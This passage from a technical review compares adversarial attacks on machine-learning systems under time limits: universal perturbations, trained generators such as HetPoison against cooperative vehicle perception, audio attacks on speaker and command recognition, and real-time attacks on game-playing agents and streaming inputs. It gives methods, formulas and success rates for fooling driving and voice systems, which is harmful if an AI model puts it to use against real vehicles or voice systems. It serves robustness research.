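For a given budget, the best perturbation fitted to an input is at least as damaging to that input as any universal pattern, because the universal pattern is one of the candidates. A fitted perturbation can also be much smaller and still change the label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that a random perturbation needs an L2 size of about 20,000 to change the label of a typical ImageNet image. By their estimate, this is the size of the smallest fitted perturbation multiplied by the square root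 of the number of input values. With about 150,000 values, the smallest fitted perturbation is therefore about 50. The universal perturbation, at 2,000, is about 40 times larger, but a tenth of the size random noise needs.

The comparison assumes that the attacker has time to find the best perturbation for the input. A rushed search may find one that works less well than a good universal pattern.

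### Fooling rates in 2025

Two attacks published in 2025 show how far offline training had come. Both used a budget of 10/255 and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

DM-UAP, a method from Zhang, Xu and colleagues, trains the pattern against a network that becomes harder to fool. For each batch, it first takes ten gradient steps on the network's parameters to make the network more accurate on the clean images, then ten on the images themselves to make them easier to classify. It then updates the pattern against the altered network and images. Both alterations start small and grow over 20 passes. A pattern that succeeds under these conditions depends less on the peculiarities of one set of parameters, so it should transfer better to other networks.

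Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, train a pattern without any photographs. Data-free methods have no real images on which to measure a loss, so they raise the activations inside a surrogate model's layers, which disrupts the features the network extracts. Earlier versions did this on random noise, which contains nothing resembling an object. Lee and colleagues noticed that the pattern itself contains features that a network classifies as objects. The network classified one whole pattern as a safe, and crops from it as brain coral or a puck. Their method, PSP-UAP, adds noise to the unfinished pattern, cuts out and enlarges random regions, and trains on these as if they were photographs. It rotates, rescales or shuffles them for variety, and gives more weight to those on which the pattern has the least effect.

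The table gives average fooling rates on five networks: AlexNet (CaffeNet in the 2016 test), GoogLeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. The transfer figures cover the 20 combinations in which the attacker computes the pattern on one network and uses it against another. The transfer averages published in 2025 include the white-box result, which raises them.

| Method | Training images | White-box | Transfer | Weakest and strongest transfer |
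|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 algorithm | 10,000 | 82.5% | 51.2% | 39.2% to 73.5% |
| DM-UAP | 10,000 | 95.9% | 64.3% | 38.9% to 95.5% |
| DM-UAP | 500 | 92.3% | 59.4% | 33.9% to 91.3% |
| PSP-UAP | none | 90.0% | 70.4% | 48.9% to 94.6% |

On these undefended networks, an attacker with white-box access can change at least nine answers in ten with no online computing. Fitting the perturbation to each input could raise this rate by only a few points. Online computing helps more when the budget is smaller, the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, or the pattern has to transfer.

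PSP-UAP, the data-free method, is weaker than DM-UAP on the network it was trained on but better on others. Comparing results from two papers is risky, since an older attack, SGA, averages 61.2% transfer in one and 63.9% in the other. Still, PSP-UAP's six-point lead is larger than that difference. Some of the high transfer rates are between VGG-16 and VGG-19, which have similar architectures. Without transfers between those two networks, the averages drop to 60.9% for DM-UAP and 67.9% for PSP-UAP.

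The term "data-free" also overstates the case, because the surrogate models were trained on ImageNet and Lee and colleagues used ImageNet's training images to choose their settings. All five victim models in the table date from 2012 to 2015, so the figures are a poor guide to current vision models.

DM-UAP, the method of Zhang, Xu and colleagues, took 2 hours and 21 minutes to train a perturbation for VGG-16, compared with 28 minutes for the plain average-loss method. They call the extra time negligible because the attacker trains the perturbation only once. DM-UAP helps most when training images are scarce. With 500 of them, it fooled ResNet-152 on 83.9% of images, compared with 18.9% for the plain method.

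### Lining up the pattern with the input

Adding a finished pattern takes almost no time, but the pattern must line up with the input. In the three-input example, $(-0.2, 0.2, -0.2)$ lowers every score by 1.2. Shifted by one place, with the last value wrapping to the front, it becomes $(-0.2, -0.2, 0.2)$ and leaves every score unchanged. Shifted by two places, it raises every score by 0.8, which strengthens the prediction of class A. An attacker who can't control the position could use $(-0.2, -0.2, -0.2)$, which is the same at every shift, but it lowers scores by only 0.4, a third of the effect of the aligned pattern.

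This problem arises with images whenever the victim crops or resizes what the camera records. A pattern computed for the network's input fits only if the attacker adds it after the cropping or resizing, or accounts for that step when training the pattern.

In live video, the attacker also doesn't know when each clip begins. Li, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, attacked C3D, a network that recognises actions in 16-frame clips. A system classifying a live stream moves a 16-frame window along it, and the attacker can't tell on which frame a window starts. The researchers computed fitted perturbations for the same frame at different positions in the clip. Even for adjacent positions, the correlation between the two perturbations was only 0.32 to 0.47. If the windows overlap, each frame also appears at several positions,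 so knowing where one window begins would not solve the problem.

Their solution was a 16-frame pattern that repeats in a loop. Every window then contains the whole pattern, starting at any of its 16 frames, and they trained it to work from each starting frame. They also trained it to disrupt one chosen action without affecting others, because a stream full of wrong labels would attract attention. The classifier mislabeled the chosen actions in more than 80% of cases. A simpler version added the same single-frame pattern to every frame, so timing didn't matter. To their surprise, it also worked in many cases, though not on all videos.

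Sound is harder to align because it has far more possible starting points. In *AdvPulse* (2020), Li, Wu and colleagues attacked systems that recognise speakers and spoken commands, using a half-second sound that can start anywhere in the speech. For a one-second command sampled 16,000 times a second, that means 8,001 possible delays. They trained the sound $\delta$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\big[L(\theta,\, x + \mathrm{shift}(\delta, \tau),\, t) + \alpha \|\delta\|_2\big],$$

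where $\tau$ is a random delay, $t$ is the label the attacker wants, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for loudness. The average over $x$ makes the pattern work on unfamiliar speech, and the average over $\tau$ makes it work at any delay. To prepare it for playback through a loudspeaker, they also averaged over recorded room echoes and background noise.

The attack succeeded in 89.2% of speaker-recognition attempts and 90.3% of command attempts in realistic settings, though its success rate averaged 76.0% inside vehicles. These patterns are less universal than the image patterns above because each covers only one pair of classes, such as one actual speaker and one target speaker. Such a pattern works on anything the actual speaker says, but not on every speaker.

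An attack described as real-time may still need its pattern to be aligned with the speech. *Real-Time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2020) presented its method as the first of its kind. But Li, Wu and colleagues point out that the method mixed the pattern with the speech before playback, which is impossible when the person is still talking. According to *GhostPrefix* (2026), most attacks that add a pattern to speech still assume the two are aligned. The paper proposes an adversarial prefix that needs no synchronisation.

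### A test at 60 frames a second

Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, compared universal and per-input attacks under a time limit. They attacked agents (programs trained to choose actions) that played the Atari games Pong, Breakout and Freeway. The games run at 60 frames a second, or 16.7 ms per frame, which leaves about 16 ms for the attack after the agent's own response time.

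The attacker had white-box access. It recorded one game, kept the moments when the choice of action mattered most, and ran a modified version of the 2016 algorithm on them. Each agent saw four frames at a time, so Tekgul and colleagues tested two methods. UAP-S uses a different pattern for each of the four frame positions, while UAP-O uses the same pattern for all four. In Pong, training took between 11 and 42 seconds for UAP-S and between 56 and 138 seconds for UAP-O. Adding either to the input took about 0.027 ms.

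With a budget of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attacks destroyed the performance of every agent except one that played Freeway. An agent that normally won Pong by 21 points lost by 21 under UAP-S and by 19.8 under UAP-O. In Freeway, a similar agent's score fell from 34 to 2.1 under UAP-S and 4.0 under UAP-O. UAP-O was slightly weaker because its single pattern has to work at any position. Random noise of the same size did little harm.

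A universal pattern can be added to each frame as it arrives, whereas FGSM needed all four frames before it could compute anything. By then the agent had already stored three of them unaltered. To change those, the attacker would have had to rewrite the agent's memory, and Tekgul and colleagues point out that anyone able to do that doesn't need adversarial perturbations. FGSM was fast enough, taking about 1.8 ms on average in Pong, well within the deadline. Because these networks are small, there was even time for several gradient steps. FGSM was also the most damaging attack overall, and cut the Freeway score to zero.

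One earlier attack, OSFW, was also too slow to run in real time. It averages gradients over the opening of each game and applies the result to the rest. In Pong, this took 5 to 7 seconds of online computing, during which the agent would have made about a hundred decisions. Tekgul and colleagues did the same calculation offline, using the recorded game, which cut the online time to 0.027 ms without making the attack less effective in Pong.

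The fitted perturbation was sometimes weaker than a universal one. Against a Pong agent trained to resist perturbations, no attack had any effect at a budget of 0.01. At 0.02, FGSM made the agent lose by 14.6 points on average, and the universal patterns by 20.6. A universal pattern also hurt a simulated walking robot's performance more than FGSM did at budgets of 0.12 and above. FGSM is fast because it takes only one gradient step, but that step doesn't always find the best perturbation for the input.

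Atari games are also an easy setting for a precomputed pattern, because the same scenes recur. Tekgul and colleagues tried the offline version of OSFW on ImageNet photographs, which vary far more, and it fooled VGG-16 on at most 30% of them. The 2016 algorithm had fooled the same network 78% of the time.

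## Generators: a perturbation in one forward pass

An attacker trains a generator offline, then runs it for a single forward pass online. This is a compromise between a universal pattern, which takes almost no computation to apply but is the same for every input, and a search, which tailors the perturbation to the input but may finish too late.

### Training a network to replace the search

PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack solve a new optimisation problem for every input and carry nothing over to the next. Amortised optimisation trains a model to predict the solutions instead. The term comes from accounting: the attacker pays for training once and spreads the cost over every later input. For a generator $G$ with parameters $\phi$, the training problem is

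$$\max_{\phi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\big[L(\theta,\, x + G_\phi(x),\, y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|G_\phi(x)\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

where the victim's parameters $\theta$ stay fixed.

Each training step begins like a step of PGD. The attacker adds the generator's output to a training input and computes the gradient of the loss on the victim model or a surrogate. The attacker then backpropagates this gradient through the generator and updates $\phi$, whereas PGD would update the perturbation directly. The update is meant to make the generator's output more effective for this input and similar ones. After training, the generator needs neither the correct label nor the victim's gradients to produce a perturbation.

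A universal pattern is a generator that gives the same output for every input. The best possible generator is therefore at least as damaging on average as the best universal pattern, though a trained generator may do less damage.

The three-input classifier from the first section shows what the input adds. No universal pattern can fool it on inputs of both classes, but a generator can read the score $s$ and choose the direction to suit:

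$$\delta = 0.2 \tanh\big(5s \cdot (-1, 1, -1)\big).$$

For an input with a score of 0.8, the formula gives a perturbation of almost exactly $(-0.2, 0.2, -0.2)$ and a new score of −0.40. For an input with a score of −0.8, the signs reverse and the score rises to 0.40, so both labels change. The formula can change the label of inputs with scores between about −1.2 and 1.2, the same range that an unlimited search could reach with this budget.

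### Keeping the output within budget

The tanh in that formula also keeps the perturbation within the budget. Its value always lies between −1 and 1, so no entry of $\delta = \varepsilon \tanh(G_\phi(x))$ can exceed $\varepsilon$ in magnitude, however large the network's raw output. With a budget of 0.2, a raw output of 2 becomes 0.193 and a raw output of 20 becomes 0.200. The attacker needs no projection step. But tanh flattens as the raw output grows. At a raw output of 2, its slope is only 7% of its slope at zero, so training slows down as the perturbation approaches the limit.

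*Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) instead shrinks the whole output until its norm fits the budget. A third option is to clip each entry. For a raw output of $(-2, 2, -1)$ and a budget of 0.2, tanh gives $(-0.193, 0.193, -0.152)$, shrinking gives $(-0.2, 0.2, -0.1)$ and clipping gives $(-0.2, 0.2, -0.2)$. Clipping uses the most budget in this case, but no gradient passes through a clipped entry, so that entry gives the generator no signal to correct a wrong sign.

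### Generators from 2017 to 2020

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained networks to turn images of handwritten digits into images that a classifier would label as a chosen digit. A tanh function in the last layer kept the pixel values valid but did not cap the perturbation, so a penalty in the loss was used to discourage large changes. When they cut the penalty's weight to a tenth, the success rate of one design rose from 69.1% to 95.9%, but the images looked less like the original digits. Baluja and Fischer also needed a separate network for each of the ten target digits.

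They argued that a generator no larger than the victim model would be faster than even FGSM, because it needs no backward pass.

Poursaeed and colleagues trained generators on ImageNet photographs to produce both universal and per-image perturbations. At a budget of 10/255, the per-image version fooled Inception v3 on 98.3% of images, compared with 82.7% for the universal version. On VGG-16 it did slightly worse than the universal version, at 80.8% against 83.7%, although it could in principle have output the universal perturbation for every image. Per-image perturbations helped most in targeted attacks, where they succeeded on 89.1% of images over ten randomly chosen target classes, compared with 52.0% for universal ones.

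Poursaeed and colleagues report that generating a perturbation for Inception v3 took 0.28 ms per image on a Titan Xp, a 2017 graphics card. On street scenes of 1,024 by 512 pixels, the same type of card needed 133 ms with one generator design and 336 ms with another. These scenes have about six times as many pixels as the usual Inception v3 input but took at least 470 times as long, so pixel count alone can't explain the difference. The 0.28 ms figure may be an average over a large batch, or the timer may have been stopped before the computation finished.

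*Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (2018) introduced AdvGAN, which trains the generator alongside a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator learns to tell perturbed images from real ones, as *NODE-AdvGAN* (2024) explains, and the generator learns to fool both the discriminator and the victim model. Training against the discriminator favours perturbed images that look natural. The attacker discards the discriminator after training, so it adds no online time.

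*Enabling Fast and Universal Audio Adversarial Attack Using Generative Model* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents a generator for audio called FAPG. It is trained to minimise the cross-entropy for the attacker's chosen label plus a penalty on the perturbation's L2 size, with its output clipped to a limit that tightens during training. All target labels share one network, and the attacker inserts a small block of learned values for the chosen label into the middle of it. For a system that recognises 109 speakers, this cut the memory needed from 259 MB, with a separate network per target, to 3.53 MB.

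FAPG took 0.05 seconds per clip on all three systems tested.

| Victim | FAPG success | PGD success | PGD time | Carlini-Wagner success | Carlini-Wagner time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands | 97.8% | 96.0% | 1.36 s | 97.9% | 9.16 s |
| Speaker recognition | 98.4% | 97.5% | 4.33 s | 98.1% | 10.74 s |
| Environmental sounds | 92.9% | 91.7% | 1.85 s | 92.6% | 4.69 s |

With a limit of 0.065 seconds, no competing attack succeeded more than 15% of the time. But Xie and colleagues set that limit at about the time of one PGD step, so PGD could not refine its first step. With 1.5 seconds, it would have succeeded on 96% of commands. FAPG also needs the whole clip before it can start, so its 0.05 seconds of computation begin only when the speaker has finished.

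Feeding the trained generator a fixed, learned signal instead of speech avoids this wait and produces a universal perturbation. This perturbation reached the target in 86% to 90% of attempts, 7 to 9 percentage points below the fitted version.

### HetPoison: a generator for cooperative perception

Wang and colleagues provide the fullest comparison between a generator and a search under a deadline. Their generator, HetPoison, attacks the five feature-sharing systems on which they timed PGD. The shared features form a grid that represents the scene from above. Vehicles with different sensors produce incompatible features, so each system must translate them before the receiving vehicle can combine them with its own.

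The five victim systems do this differently. HEAL trains each new type of sender to produce features in a shared format. STAMP converts features to a common format at the sender and back at the receiver. CodeFilling replaces each feature with the nearest entry in a shared codebook and transmits only the entry's number. GenComm transmits a small spatial summary, and the receiver uses a diffusion model to regenerate the full features from it. A diffusion model is a type of generative model that starts from random noise. UniTrans uses a transformer to translate between any pair of vehicles.

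The attacker controls one participating vehicle and wants the receiver to miss real objects. During training, HetPoison minimises the average confidence that the detector assigns to boxes around real objects, plus a smaller term from a discriminator like AdvGAN's. Online, it reads the features that the vehicles broadcast and outputs

$$\delta = \varepsilon(x) \odot \tanh\big(G_\phi(x)\big), \qquad \varepsilon_i(x) = \varepsilon \cdot \max\big(|f_i|,\, \overline{|f|}\big),$$

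where $f$ holds the receiver's own features, $\overline{|f|}$ is their average magnitude, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The budget is therefore relative, and it is large. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the attacker can change each value by as much as the receiver's own feature at that position. On STAMP, HetPoison's perturbation was about as large as the message it altered. No person looks at these features, so the attacker doesn't need to keep the change too faint to see, though automatic checks may still notice it.

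The network has about 5 million parameters and took 2.0 ms per frame on the Jetson AGX Thor for each of the five systems it attacked. A search with 500 gradient steps (five starts of 100 Adam steps) took between 2.3 and 28.6 seconds. The search also had access to the correct labels and the victim's gradients for every frame, neither of which HetPoison used online.

The table gives average precision (AP) on OPV2V-H, a simulated driving dataset, at $\varepsilon = 1$. A detection counts as correct if the area its box shares with the real object's box is at least half of their combined area. The column for timely searches gives the best result among PGD runs of one, two and five steps that finish within 100 ms, including the time for the receiver's fusion and detection.

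| Victim | No attack | Random noise | Best timely search | 500-step search | HetPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEAL | 0.866 | 0.744 | 0.374 | 0.277 | 0.200 |
| STAMP | 0.899 | 0.716 | 0.224 | 0.136 | 0.063 |
| CodeFilling | 0.876 | 0.873 | 0.825 | 0.800 | 0.709 |
| GenComm | 0.880 | 0.877 | 0.856 | 0.369 | 0.768 |
| UniTrans | 0.882 | 0.866 | none | 0.062 | 0.128 |

With unlimited time, the PGD search outperforms HetPoison on GenComm and UniTrans. Under a 100 ms deadline, HetPoison does the most damage on all five systems. Its advantage is largest on UniTrans, where not even one PGD step finishes in time, while HetPoison leaves 56 ms to spare after fusion and detection. On GenComm, neither method does much damage before the deadline.

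The ranking depends on the budget $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 1.5$, the 500-step search overtakes HetPoison on HEAL (0.088 against 0.130) and STAMP (0.022 against 0.032), so CodeFilling is the only system on which the generator still wins when there is no time limit.

AP also drops when a detector reports objects that don't exist, so it can drop even if the attack hid nothing. On HEAL and STAMP, HetPoison erased 76% and 91% of the objects that the receiver would otherwise have detected, and false detections fell. On UniTrans, it erased 75%, but false detections rose from about 5 to 55 per frame, which is an obvious sign that something is wrong.

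Wang and colleagues repeated the tests on V2X-Real, a dataset recorded with two vehicles and two roadside units. HetPoison again did more damage than the 500-step search on HEAL and STAMP, and less on GenComm and UniTrans. But it worked far better on GenComm than it had in simulation, cutting AP from 0.771 to 0.153 when both sensors were laser scanners.

A universal pattern would have been even faster, but it was much weaker. At $\varepsilon = 1$ on OPV2V-H, it left AP at 0.634 on HEAL, 0.589 on STAMP and 0.773 on UniTrans. Wang and colleagues fitted it to only 80 frames, but that probably doesn't explain the weakness, since HetPoison did as well on HEAL with 100 training frames as with the full set. Objects appear at different places on the grid in every frame, so a fixed pattern can't concentrate on them.

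### Why more steps did not rescue the search

On HEAL, one PGD step lowered AP to 0.374, and fifty steps lowered it to 0.373. The extra steps made little difference because PGD's objective didn't quite match the attacker's goal, not because the search lacked time.

The detector assigns a confidence to each candidate box in each cell of the grid. The attacker's loss covers only the candidates that match a real object. In HEAL, STAMP and CodeFilling, the stages after the attacked features treat each cell separately, so a candidate's confidence depends only on the features in its own cell. The gradient is therefore zero in any cell without a matching candidate. Wang and colleagues found non-zero gradients on 0.66% to 0.73% of the values in the attacker's message.

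PGD doesn't move a value whose gradient is zero, so the perturbation on over 99% of the message stays at its starting value, whether that is zero or random noise. Candidates in neighbouring cells can then still produce a box that overlaps the object by half, which counts as a detection. On HEAL and STAMP, the 500-step search reached a lower loss than HetPoison but left AP higher.

HetPoison's network is convolutional, so it applies the same small filters across the whole grid. This ties its output at one cell to its output at nearby cells, so learning to suppress an object also changes the output at the cells around that object. To test whether this mattered, Wang and colleagues removed the part of the perturbation outside the cells that had a gradient. The loss stayed the same, but AP on HEAL rose from 0.201 to 0.326. When they kept only the outside part, AP was almost the same as without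 an attack, so the neighbouring cells matter only once the main candidates are gone.

To separate the effect of the network's structure from that of its offline training, Wang and colleagues trained a fresh generator on each test frame for 500 steps, using that frame's labels. It reached 0.217 on HEAL, 0.082 on STAMP and 0.710 on CodeFilling, close to HetPoison and better than the 500-step search. So on these systems, most of the extra damage comes from the convolutional structure, while offline training makes the attack fast. A search might do as well if its loss also covered neighbouring candidates. The one alternative loss they tried for the search still covered only the candidates matching real objects, and it didn't help.

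The usual step size added to the problem. Earlier attacks on cooperative perception used the same step for every value, 2.5 times the average budget divided by the number of steps. On these three systems, 79% to 91% of the features are zero because they represent empty background, which lowers the average. Suppose nine of ten features are 0 and the tenth, which represents an object, is 2. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the budget is 0.2 for each of the nine and 2 for the tenth, an average of 0.38. All the steps together can then move the tenth value by at most 0.95, less than half its budget.

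With this uniform step size, fifty iterations of PGD lowered AP less than random noise did, leaving it at 0.822 on HEAL and 0.727 on STAMP. Scaling the step size to each value's own budget lowered AP to 0.373 and 0.217. Testing with only the uniform step size would have greatly overstated the robustness of both systems.

CodeFilling limits every attacker, because only changes large enough to select a different codebook entry reach the receiver. HetPoison changed 73% of the entries, and the 500-step search changed 14%. When Wang and colleagues let a hypothetical attacker send any entries, AP still didn't fall below 0.686, which is close to the 0.709 under HetPoison.

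### Recovering the training time

Training one generator took between 6 and 16 minutes. Wang and colleagues calculate that the attacker recovers this time after 70 to 390 frames. The number of frames is

$$N = \frac{T_{\text{train}}}{t_{\text{search}} - t_{\text{generator}}}.$$

For HEAL, training takes 15 minutes, which equals the search time for about 390 frames at 2.3 seconds per frame. For GenComm, training takes just as long, but the search takes 13 seconds per frame, so the training time equals the search time for only about 70 frames.

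The calculation assumes that the attacker would otherwise run the 500-step search on every frame, which no attacker with a 100 ms deadline could do. A single PGD step on HEAL takes 6.1 ms, only 4.1 ms more than HetPoison takes per frame. Compared with that single step, HetPoison would need about 220,000 frames to recover its training time, or six hours of driving at ten frames a second.

It also leaves out what it takes to obtain labelled driving data and a working copy of the victim system to train against, and to train more generators for other victims or budgets. If the training ran on a faster machine than the Jetson, the comparison favours the generator even more. For an attacker with a deadline, the total computing time matters less than when the computing happens, and all 15 minutes of it happen before the first frame arrives.

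### What one pass cannot do

The main HetPoison results depend on good knowledge of the victim, because Wang and colleagues trained each generator against the same model it later attacked. HetPoison needs no access to the victim's gradients online because the attacker has already used them offline.

An attacker without that access has to train on a surrogate, and Baluja and Fischer found in 2017 that generators transferred poorly. One generator succeeded on 82.5% of digits against the classifier it was trained on, but on only 7.7% to 28.9% against four others. The rate was 15.7% against the one that differed only in its random starting weights. Training against several networks at once improves transfer, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019).

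HetPoison transfers better between some systems than others, as the AP figures at $\varepsilon = 1$ show. The rows give the system used for training, and the columns give the system under attack.

| Trained on | HEAL | STAMP | CodeFilling | UniTrans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEAL | 0.200 | 0.072 | 0.855 | 0.564 |
| STAMP | 0.204 | 0.063 | 0.847 | 0.656 |
| CodeFilling | 0.159 | 0.109 | 0.709 | 0.800 |
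| UniTrans | 0.155 | 0.126 | 0.863 | 0.128 |

HEAL and STAMP are vulnerable to every generator in the table, and the generators trained on CodeFilling and UniTrans damaged HEAL more than its own did. CodeFilling, whose AP without an attack is 0.876, is barely affected by any generator but its own, because its codebook rounds away the others' changes. Training a generator on HEAL and STAMP together did not make it more effective against UniTrans, whose AP stayed at 0.603. GenComm is missing from the table because its messages have a different format, so generators for the other systems can't produce a perturbation for it.

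Transfer from simulation to the real world also failed in the one case Wang and colleagues could test. A GenComm generator trained on simulated traffic left AP on V2X-Real at 0.744 with laser scanners, while one trained on real data lowered it to 0.153.

GenComm's diffusion model draws fresh noise for every frame, and Wang and colleagues attribute HetPoison's weak result in simulation to a single pass being unable to adapt to that noise. A generator's perturbation is indeed fixed before the victim draws the noise, but the same is true for any attacker who has to send a message first. The 500-step search drew new noise at each step and still lowered AP to 0.369, and a search that averaged its gradients over eight draws did about as well, at 0.382, so both perturbations worked without being fitted to one particular draw.

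A more likely explanation is that GenComm requires a perturbation fitted closely to each frame, and HetPoison didn't learn to produce one. When the generator was trained afresh on each frame, it reached 0.350 despite the noise. Averaging over four noise draws during HetPoison's training changed its result only from 0.768 to 0.757, well within the variation between training runs.

Where a single pass falls short, an attacker with time left could use the generator's output as the starting point for a short search.

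### Is a generator itself too slow?

Guesmi and colleagues argue that algorithms that work on a specific input need too much computation to run under time constraints. Generators also work on a specific input, so the objection applies to them if a forward pass takes too long.

The street-scene generators of Poursaeed and colleagues took 133 ms and 336 ms to produce a perturbation, so they would have been 4 and 10 frames late on a camera running at 30 frames a second. A current graphics processor would be faster, but a generator for high-resolution images can still be a large network.

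HetPoison's 2.0 ms is 2% of its 100 ms deadline, so the objection fails there. The generator's delay depends on its size and the size of the input, while each step of a search runs the victim forward and backward. One PGD step therefore took longer on slower victims, while HetPoison's time was the same on all five systems. On V2VAM, a system for vehicles with identical sensors, HetPoison needed 18 ms and one PGD step needed 121 ms. Generators therefore save the most time against large victims and may save none against small ones, such as the Atari agents that Tekgul and colleagues attacked with FGSM in 1.8 ms.

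HetPoison's perturbation also works after a short delay. When Wang and colleagues applied it one frame late, AP rose by at most 0.008 on HEAL, STAMP, CodeFilling and GenComm. Consecutive frames are 100 ms apart, so a generator fifty times slower would have been nearly as effective on these systems, provided it could still process ten frames a second.

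## Attacking an input that is still arriving

The audio generator FAPG can start only when the speaker has finished, and by then the victim's microphone has recorded the command. To change the result, the attacker has to add sound while the person is still talking, without knowing how the word will end. This is a just-in-time attack, in which the attacker computes the perturbation as the input arrives.

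### The causal constraint

Gong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, put this restriction into a formula. An input consists of $n$ data points $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that arrive in order, such as the samples of a recording. The perturbation at time $t$ is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} g(x_1, \dots, x_{t-d-1}) & \text{if } d+1 < t \le n, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $g$ is the attacker's program and $d$ is the delay, in data points, from processing the data and emitting the perturbation. With $d = 0$, the perturbation at the tenth point can depend on the first nine. With $d = 3$, it can depend only on the first six. The first $d+1$ points always pass unaltered, whereas a universal pattern, which ignores the input, could begin at once.

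The attacker therefore faces a tradeoff: waiting reveals more of the input but leaves less of it to change, and once the whole input has arrived, none of it can be changed.

The three-input classifier from the first section, with score $s = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3 - 0.5$, shows how waiting weakens an attack. Suppose its inputs arrive one after another, and the attacker doesn't know beforehand whether they belong to class A or class B, which need opposite perturbations. A first value of 0.6 makes class A likely, but by then only $x_2$ and $x_3$ are left to change. With a budget of 0.2, changing them lowers the score by at most $0.2 \times (2+1) = 0.6$. The full input $(0.6, 0.4, 0.3)$ has a score of 0.8, so the attack leaves it at 0.2, still in class A. Changing all three values would have lowered the score by 1.2, enough to move the input to class B. If the attacker also needs one time step for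 processing, only $x_3$ is left, and the score drops by at most 0.2.

Waiting helps only if the early part of an input carries information about the rest. Gong and colleagues argue that it usually does, because inputs such as speech follow regular patterns.

### Learning from a slower attack

Gong and colleagues trained the attacker's program by imitation. They first ran a slow attack, called the expert, on complete recordings. They then trained a recurrent neural network to predict the expert's answer from the part of the recording that had arrived so far. A recurrent network processes a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary of the earlier steps, called a hidden state. They had considered reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, but the reward would come only after the whole command, which makes it hard to tell which earlier decisions had helped.

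The victim model recognised ten one-second commands, such as "yes" and "stop", with 88.7% accuracy. The perturbation consisted of five 0.01-second bursts of noise, so the attacker only had to decide when to play them. The expert searched for the best times using differential evolution, which keeps a set of candidate solutions and combines them into new ones. This required the victim's confidence scores but no gradients. With ten candidates and 75 rounds, it took roughly 750 queries per recording, far too many to complete during a live command.

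The trained network needed no queries. It re-estimated the five best times every 0.01 seconds. If an estimated time had arrived or already passed, the attacker played the burst immediately.

At the highest volume tested, this attack changed the victim's answer on up to 43.5% of recordings, compared with 90.5% for the best expert. It clearly outperformed random noise, and at most volumes it succeeded 30% to 50% as often as the expert it had learned from.

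The average errors suggest that acting too early explains little of the gap. The bursts were 0.1135 seconds away from the expert's times on average, but even the estimates based on the complete recording were off by 0.1091 seconds, so missing information added only about 0.004 seconds. Early action was more noticeable in one recording that Gong and colleagues plotted, where the estimates settled only after half of the speech had arrived and the attacker had already played three of the five bursts. Most of the average error arose because the network imitated the expert poorly. Differential evolution involves chance, so the expert could give different times for the same recording, which made it harder to imitate.

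These timing errors don't translate directly into failed attacks, because several sets of times may fool the victim. A burst 0.11 seconds away from the expert's choice may still work. Gong and colleagues don't report a direct test, which would play the bursts at the times estimated from the complete recording and count how often the attack succeeds. They also added the noise to the recordings digitally, which leaves out the distortion and loss of volume between a loudspeaker and a microphone.

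### Filling in the missing input

A voice-command system gives one answer at the end, but a self-driving car has to choose a steering angle for every frame. *Online Evasion Attacks on Recurrent Models* (Joe, Shin and Hamm, 2022) studies recurrent models that, like the car's, produce an output at every step. Perturbing the current frame changes the model's hidden state, so it also affects later outputs. The attacker would like to plan for those outputs, but the frames they depend on don't exist yet.

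Joe and colleagues fill the gap with predictions. A second network, trained offline, predicts the next $K$ inputs, and the attacker runs PGD on the real current input followed by the predicted ones:

$$\delta_t = \arg\min_{\|\delta_t\| \le \varepsilon} \Big( L_t + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=t+1}^{t+K} L_i\Big] \Big).$$

Here $L_i$ measures how far the victim's output at step $i$ is from the output the attacker wants, and the average is over possible futures. The attacker plans perturbations for the predicted inputs too, but applies only $\delta_t$ and repeats the calculation when the next input arrives.

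The predictive attack was tested on six datasets, including hospital records, electricity consumption and driving video. It was compared with a greedy attack, which considers only the current output, and a "clairvoyant" attack, which is impossible in practice because it uses the true future inputs. At the largest budgets tested, the predictive attack did 98% as well as the clairvoyant one on average, and 38% better than the greedy one.

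Accurate predictions contributed little to this result. When Joe and colleagues replaced the predicted inputs with inputs drawn at random from past data, the attack was still 93% as effective. Even unrelated inputs let PGD account for how a perturbation travels through the victim model's hidden state.

The attack can still work when its predictions are poor. When the researchers mixed 40% random noise into the predicted inputs, it still outperformed the greedy attack on four of the five datasets in that test. On the fifth, where the victim model identifies people from their movements, the noise reduced the share of time steps with the attacker's chosen label from 34% to 25%, below the greedy attack's 28%.

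Each step took 0.03 seconds for hospital records, which arrive hourly, and 0.05 seconds for electricity consumption readings, which arrive every ten minutes, so both delays were negligible. For driving video, each step took 0.25 seconds, while a new frame arrives about every 0.03 seconds. The attack was therefore too slow for the only one of these three datasets with a tight deadline, even though the images were only 64 by 64 pixels. Joe and colleagues suggest using dedicated hardware or a smaller prediction network to speed it up.

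Their definition of an online attack also lets the attacker see the current input before perturbing it, which Gong and colleagues' formula rules out even when $d = 0$. The driving results therefore show how much damage the attack could do if computing the perturbation took no time.

Joe and colleagues also compared their predictive attack with imitation, using victim models for which only the last output counted. The predictive attack achieved 88% to 100% of the clairvoyant attack's success rate, while imitation achieved 24% to 94%. Imitation is faster because it needs only a forward pass at each step, while the predictive attack runs PGD. An attacker with a short deadline may therefore have to settle for imitation.

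### Predicting the perturbation directly

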